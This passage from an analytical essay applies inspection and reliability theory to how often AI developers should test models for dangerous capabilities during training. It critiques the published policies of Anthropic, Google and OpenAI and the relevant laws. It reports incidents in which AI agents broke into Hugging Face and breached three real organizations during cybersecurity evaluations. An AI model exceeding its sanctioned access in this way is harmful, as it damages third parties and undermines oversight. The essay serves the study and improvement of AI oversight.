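If each evaluation has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n evaluations is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For 15 evaluations that is 26%, and for the 63 evaluations of the minimax schedule it is 72%. Testing separately for three capabilities in each of 15 rounds raises it to 60%. (These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the whole schedule takes place.)

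Frequent testing also makes each alarm less likely to be real. With an evaluation every 6.7 days, the chance of a new crossing in one interval is about 1.5%. If the test never misses, only 43% of alarms are real. With 63 evenly spaced evaluations, a crossing in any one interval is much less likely, and only 15% of alarms are real.

The obvious response is to test again after an alarm. If the second test is independent and also has a 2% false-alarm rate, both tests raise a false alarm once in 2,500 evaluations on average. The chance of at least one confirmed false alarm is then 0.6% over 15 evaluations and 2.5% over 63.

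If confirming an alarm takes three days and training continues, each real crossing costs another $30 million. Pausing the run instead costs $6 million, at $2 million a day as before, and avoids that loss if nobody uses the model during the pause. The developer should pause if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20%, the ratio of the two daily costs. The chance is above 20% for an alarm from the 6.7-day schedule but not for one from the schedule with 63 evenly spaced evaluations, so in the second case the developer should continue training while it retests.

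A retest after an alarm should use new questions and a different scoring method, because rerunning a faulty test may only repeat the error. It should also be more thorough than the first test. If it misses 30% of real capabilities, the developer will dismiss 30% of the first test's correct alarms. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, puts the more thorough tests second. If preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability, the developer runs in-depth tests that add fine-tuning and tools.

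The cost of false alarms also lengthens the best interval between evaluations. Berrade (2011), in *A two-phase inspection policy with imperfect testing*, discusses fire detectors that respond to ultraviolet and infrared radiation from sources other than fires. Her model includes a fixed cost for each false alarm expected before a failure. Adding this cost to the square-root rule replaces c with c + φA, where φ is the chance of a false alarm per evaluation and A is its cost. If a three-day pause and a retest together cost $6.5 million, a 2% false-alarm rate adds $130,000 to each round, and the best interval rises from 6.7 days to 7.5.

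### Tests that damage equipment

Inspections can also cause the failures they are meant to find. Wattanapanom and Shaw (1979), in *Optimal Inspection Schedules for Failure Detection*, study a system whose failure rate rises with every test, and give algorithms for finding the best test times when the failure time has a uniform or exponential distribution. In *A Hazardous-Inspection Model*, inspecting a sound device may impair it, but finding an existing impairment lets the engineer prolong the device's life.

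In *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues examined safety tests at nuclear power stations for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the full study as *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (1992). They estimated a 6.7% chance that a quarterly test of the valves on a reactor's main steam lines disturbs the plant enough to force a shutdown, which carries a small risk of an accident.

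They compared the risk the test causes with the risk it detects, both measured as the yearly chance of reactor core damage. At the standard interval of 91 days, the test detects about three times as much risk as it causes. At intervals shorter than 54 days, it causes more than it detects. At least one plant was testing every two weeks.

The calculation has the same form as the square-root rule, with risk in place of money, so the total risk is lowest at the interval where the test causes as much risk as it detects. By this calculation, an NRC document puts the best interval for this kind of test at about two months, and a slightly longer one adds little risk. Kim and colleagues warn against extending an interval too far, for example by more than doubling it, because operators may make more mistakes in a test they rarely perform.

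Tests can also wear equipment out. Kim and colleagues estimated that monthly tests of an emergency diesel generator do more good than harm for the first 61 tests after an overhaul, or about five years, and quarterly tests for the first 111, or about 28 years. They advise caution about these figures because the data came from several different generators.

Evaluators test copies of an AI model, so testing doesn't wear out the one in training. Wattanapanom and Shaw's inspection model would apply if the developer trained the AI on records of the tests, because each test could then help teach the skill it measures. Otherwise, the steam valves are the closer comparison, because the harm from testing falls on something other than what is being tested.

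### Evaluations that reached real systems

AI evaluations caused harm of this kind in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations, as an earlier section described. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

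How this risk affects the schedule depends on which models can cause the harm. If a badly configured test is dangerous whatever the model's level, the expected harm is part of the cost of each round. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of an incident that costs $100 million. This raises the cost of a round from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and the best interval between rounds increases from 6.7 to 11.6 days.

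If only a model that has crossed the threshold can break out, the interval should stay the same. With perfect tests, every crossing leads to exactly one evaluation of a dangerous model, the one that detects it. Testing less often just postpones that evaluation, so the developer can reduce its expected harm only by making the test safer.

Safer conditions are the better investment in the first case too. Suppose stronger isolation, such as separate computers with no internet access, adds $200,000 to each round and makes an incident a tenth as likely. Each round then costs $0.8 million, including the remaining harm. The best interval between rounds is 8.5 days, and the cost per day is 27% lower than with the riskier tests.

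A short halt in evaluations to fix the test environment can cost less than the harm it avoids. In the illustrative run, the expected loss from late detection is $4.9 million over three weeks without tests. Testing as usual over the same period would cost about $3.1 million, including its own expected loss from late detection. The halt therefore adds about $1.8 million, which is less than the $3 million of expected harm from three rounds of the risky test. This would not hold for a halt of several months, because the loss grows with the square of the halt's length.

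Removing a model's refusals and giving it more tools makes a miss less likely but also makes the test more dangerous. Suppose a harmless test misses half of all crossings, and a stronger one at the same price misses only 10% but carries the $1 million of expected harm per round. If misses are independent, switching to the stronger test raises the cost per day by about 11% without the better isolation, but lowers it by about 19% with it. The developer should therefore isolate the test environment before strengthening the test.

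## Judging a developer's evaluation schedule

Outsiders can't watch a training run, so they can judge a developer's evaluation schedule only by what it publishes. In 2023 and 2024 this was fairly easy, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published rules for testing at every 2x, 4x or 6x increase in effective compute. By mid-2026 all three had removed those multiples from their policies. The intervals that remain mostly determine when a company reports on risk, and rarely when it tests.

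### How Anthropic's test interval disappeared

Anthropic publishes its policy changes with reasons, which makes its rule the easiest to trace. In October 2024 it kept its 4x rule but raised the maximum time between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic also disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering.

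The same revision dropped the 6x safety buffer. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and said it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

The 4x and six-month rule lasted through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, replaced it with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy no longer sets any interval, in time or compute, for tests during training.

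Anthropic gives two main reasons for its new approach. The first is that if one company pauses alone, less careful rivals may set the pace of AI development. The second is that Anthropic can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. These are reasons to make promises about safeguards more flexible, but not to drop the test interval. A company can test copies of a model without slowing training, and it can promise to test every month without naming the tests.

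The rewrite also changed what happens after a bad result. Anthropic originally committed to pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. Version 3.4 commits the company to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The change matters for scheduling because an early warning is of little use if the developer may carry on regardless.

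### How long a Risk Report can leave a model out

Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose the company starts using a new model internally on the day after a coverage date. The report published 29 days later need not mention it, and the next report may come six months after that. The model could therefore be in use for about 213 days before a Risk Report covers it.

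Two further rules can shorten that gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which may be long after the model gained the capability. In reliability terms, the deadline runs from the detection of the failure, so it doesn't limit how long the failure can go undetected.

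A model that is still in training, and that nobody has deployed even internally, falls outside the reports altogether. The 100-day illustrative run could start and finish between two of them. If the developer tested only the final checkpoint, the expected cost would be about $104 million, compared with $13.5 million for 15 evenly spaced evaluations. (This assumes, as before, that an undetected capability costs $10 million a day from the moment of the crossing.)

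Anthropic may well test more often than its policy requires. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on a review before internal deployment and on monitoring during training. It also lists the possibility that capabilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment. In 2024, the company had assumed that capabilities would improve smoothly when it judged that it did not need a buffer.

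In November 2026 Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Using a model this way is a step in exposure. The delay leaves time for an expert assessment just before that step, but it doesn't set an interval for any earlier tests.

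### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) ties testing to events. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it compares various checkpoints with the last fully assessed one after each post-training run. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for its safety.

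This is a form of two-stage testing, and it adapts to progress better than a fixed compute multiple, but the comparison comes at the end of a post-training run. If reinforcement learning lasts 100 days, the framework doesn't commit Google to a test on any particular day before the last. It says only that Google manages risk throughout development "as appropriate".

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark significant risks that can arise below the critical levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, misalignment, and automated AI research. A tracked level could serve as a warning for the critical level above it, but Google based these levels on where harm might begin, and the definition doesn't guarantee any particular amount of time between the two.

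Google sets alert thresholds for the critical levels, which are meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This is close to a verbal version of the condition τ ≤ h − r from the delay-time model. But the framework doesn't give the size of the "safety buffer", the time to the next assessment or the time Google needs to respond, so an outsider can't check whether the condition holds.

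Google says it may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate. The earlier cybersecurity example shows how large these changes might have to be. The score rises by an average of 0.5 points a day, with the same volatility as before, and 60 is the dangerous level. If the next assessment is 30 days away and the developer accepts a 5% chance of a crossing before then, the alert threshold must be about 25. If the score starts rising by 1 point a day, the developer must either lower the threshold to about 10 or reassess the model after 19 days to keep the risk at 5%. Both changes would have to be larger if the developer also needed time to respond.

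The provision is sound in principle, but Google is free not to use it. The company may also raise an alert threshold after a model has passed it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. That makes sense after a false alarm, but if the threshold rises after every alert, the warning window gets shorter each time.

### OpenAI's gates

OpenAI dropped its 2x rule when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Its measures since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also depend on events. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring, alignment work and containment at all stages of training. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying it would keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to check the model's behavior and the company's safeguards.

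A developer that holds a training run until the evidence is in is using a gate, a check required before exposure increases. OpenAI proposed a similar gate in its September paper on safety cases. A gate ensures that a test takes place before the run, but a model that passes on day 0 can still cross a capability threshold on day 5, so the developer also needs to set an interval for tests during the run.

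OpenAI has, unusually, stated a response time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The limit applies only to monitoring alerts, and reviewing capability evaluation results takes longer.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring tests during training. Developers that sign it must name and justify the points at which they will run lighter evaluations. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. For their most capable models, they must also update the safety reports they send to the EU's AI Office, generally at least every six months. The Code doesn't set a maximum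 gap between evaluations.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Neither law sets an interval for tests during training.

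SB 53 may even discourage developers from setting a fixed testing interval themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Finishing three days late might violate a framework that promises tests every three months, while a framework that promises tests "as appropriate" is very hard to violate.

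A developer can also keep its strictest promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic says that where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it handles them in separate compliance frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

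Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since called for stronger laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

### How twelve companies scored

In its December 2025 assessment, SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, including how often each company commits to evaluating its models. On that criterion, Anthropic scored 100% and was the only company to give a frequency in both fixed time and effective compute. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less, and the other three fell in between.

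Anthropic removed the rule behind its perfect score about two months after the assessment. Google has also since published version 3.1 of its framework, so the scores apply to an earlier set of promises.

A high score for frequency doesn't mean a company manages risk well. Naver scored only 8% for risk treatment, a category that includes evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic had the highest total score, 34%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI cautions that it scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that scoring involves judgment.

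Its broader criticism is that the frameworks leave companies too much discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, an advisory group reviews evaluation results, but the company's leadership can decide without it, and the board may reverse leadership's decision. SaferAI found that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means much of the vagueness isn't due to immature science.

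### For and against fixed intervals

One argument for letting developers decide when to evaluate is that no single measure works for scheduling evaluations across AI training any longer. Compute multiples can miss the gains from reinforcement learning and new tools described earlier. Fixed time intervals can also force a company to retest a model after a trivial update, yet leave a large improvement untested until the next scheduled date.

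Anthropic argued in 2024 that testing less often can make the tests better. Under the formula for random misses, a test every three months that misses a capability half the time has a mean detection delay of about 137 days. Testing every six months instead shortens that delay only if the better tests miss less than 20% of the time. If the quarterly tests miss less than a third of the time, switching to six months lengthens the mean delay even if the new tests are perfect.

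A team that is too busy to improve its elicitation may miss the same capability every three months. One thorough test would then be more useful than any number of rushed ones, which supports Anthropic's argument. Anthropic's own account of the elicitation techniques it was missing suggests that this was a real danger.

But a company can test both often and thoroughly. It can run cheap automated tests on a fixed schedule and let its staff decide when to do expert assessments, which cause most of the overwork.

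A trigger based on measured progress also depends on the quality of the measurement. If a dangerous skill appears without much change in general benchmarks, Google's comparison of checkpoints may not trigger a full assessment. A maximum interval between assessments limits how long the skill can go untested, because the next test takes place even if no one has noticed a change.

Another advantage of fixed intervals in days is that outsiders can check them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that information about compute and training is commercially sensitive. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model has reached a 4x increase. On balance, developers should publish a maximum gap in days for their automated tests, add triggers for large changes, and keep discretion over the rest.

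### Seven things to look for

A reader can judge any published schedule by marking each of seven items as stated, inferable from other published facts, or absent. To check whether a promise is too vague to count as stated, the reader can imagine the developer breaking it. If no possible event would break the promise, the item is absent.

1. The clock. The schedule may run on days, compute, completed training runs or deployments. A reader who wants to compare schedules has to convert them all to days, which for a compute rule requires an estimate of how fast the run uses compute.
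2. The longest possible gap. This is the longest time in days between tests that the rules permit, including any grace period.
3. The warning window. The developer should say how far its warning level is from the dangerous one, and give evidence from past models. A multiple of compute with no evidence is only a target.
4. The response time. It runs from the test to the moment when safeguards are in place or training has stopped, so it includes the time to get and review the results.
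5. The miss probability. The developer can estimate it by planting known capabilities in test models, or by recording what its evaluations failed to find.
6. The steps that trigger a test. These should include internal use, access to new tools, a change of training method and public release.
7. The person who may postpone a test. A reader should look for a name or job title, a limit on the delay, and a duty to tell someone outside the project.

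OpenAI has published one example of the record the fifth item calls for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it learned. These were failures of behavior rather than capability, and one case doesn't give a rate. But a company that published every such case, along with the number of failures its evaluations did catch, would give outsiders a basis for estimating β.

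If the second, third and fourth items are all available, the reader can check whether the longest gap plus the response time fits within the warning window. If there is no window, the reader can instead ask what loss would justify the gap. Rearranging the square-root rule gives

v = 2c/(λτ²)

With the illustrative values for c and λ, a six-month interval is the cheapest choice only if an undetected capability costs about $13,500 a day. For a three-month interval, the figure is about $54,000 a day. Anyone who thinks the loss is much larger has a reason to ask for more frequent tests, although the best interval also depends on their estimates of c and λ.

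Finally, the reader should compare the developer's policy with the tests it ran. If a system card (the safety document published with a new model) lists which checkpoints the developer tested and when, the reader can work out the actual gaps between tests.

### Anthropic's policy as an example

The table applies the procedure to version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

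| Item | Mark | What the policy provides |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Stated for reports, absent for tests | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Longest gap | Inferable for reports, absent for tests | About 213 days before a Risk Report covers a new model, unless a separate analysis comes first |
| Warning window | Absent | Danger thresholds, but no distance from an earlier level |
| Response time | Stated for publication, absent for safeguards | 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model |
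| Miss probability | Absent | No estimate |
| Steps that trigger a test | Partly stated | An analysis for a much more capable public model, or after a finding about an internal one |
| Who may postpone | Inferable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

The most serious gap is the missing warning window. One threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling, so a good forecast could provide some warning. If the company notices the doubling only after it happens, the warning comes too late. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it doesn't set any.

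The last row can only be inferred, because the policy sets no test dates that could be postponed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

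Outside review can't fully make up for the missing testing interval. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer can find a late Risk Report but not a late test, because the policy sets no dates for tests. The policy guarantees a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. The trust can request a review in other cases.

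In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. With that access, the team could look up the dates of every evaluation during a run and compare the longest gap between them with Anthropic's estimate of the warning window. It could publish the comparison measured in days, so Anthropic would not have to reveal how much compute the run used.
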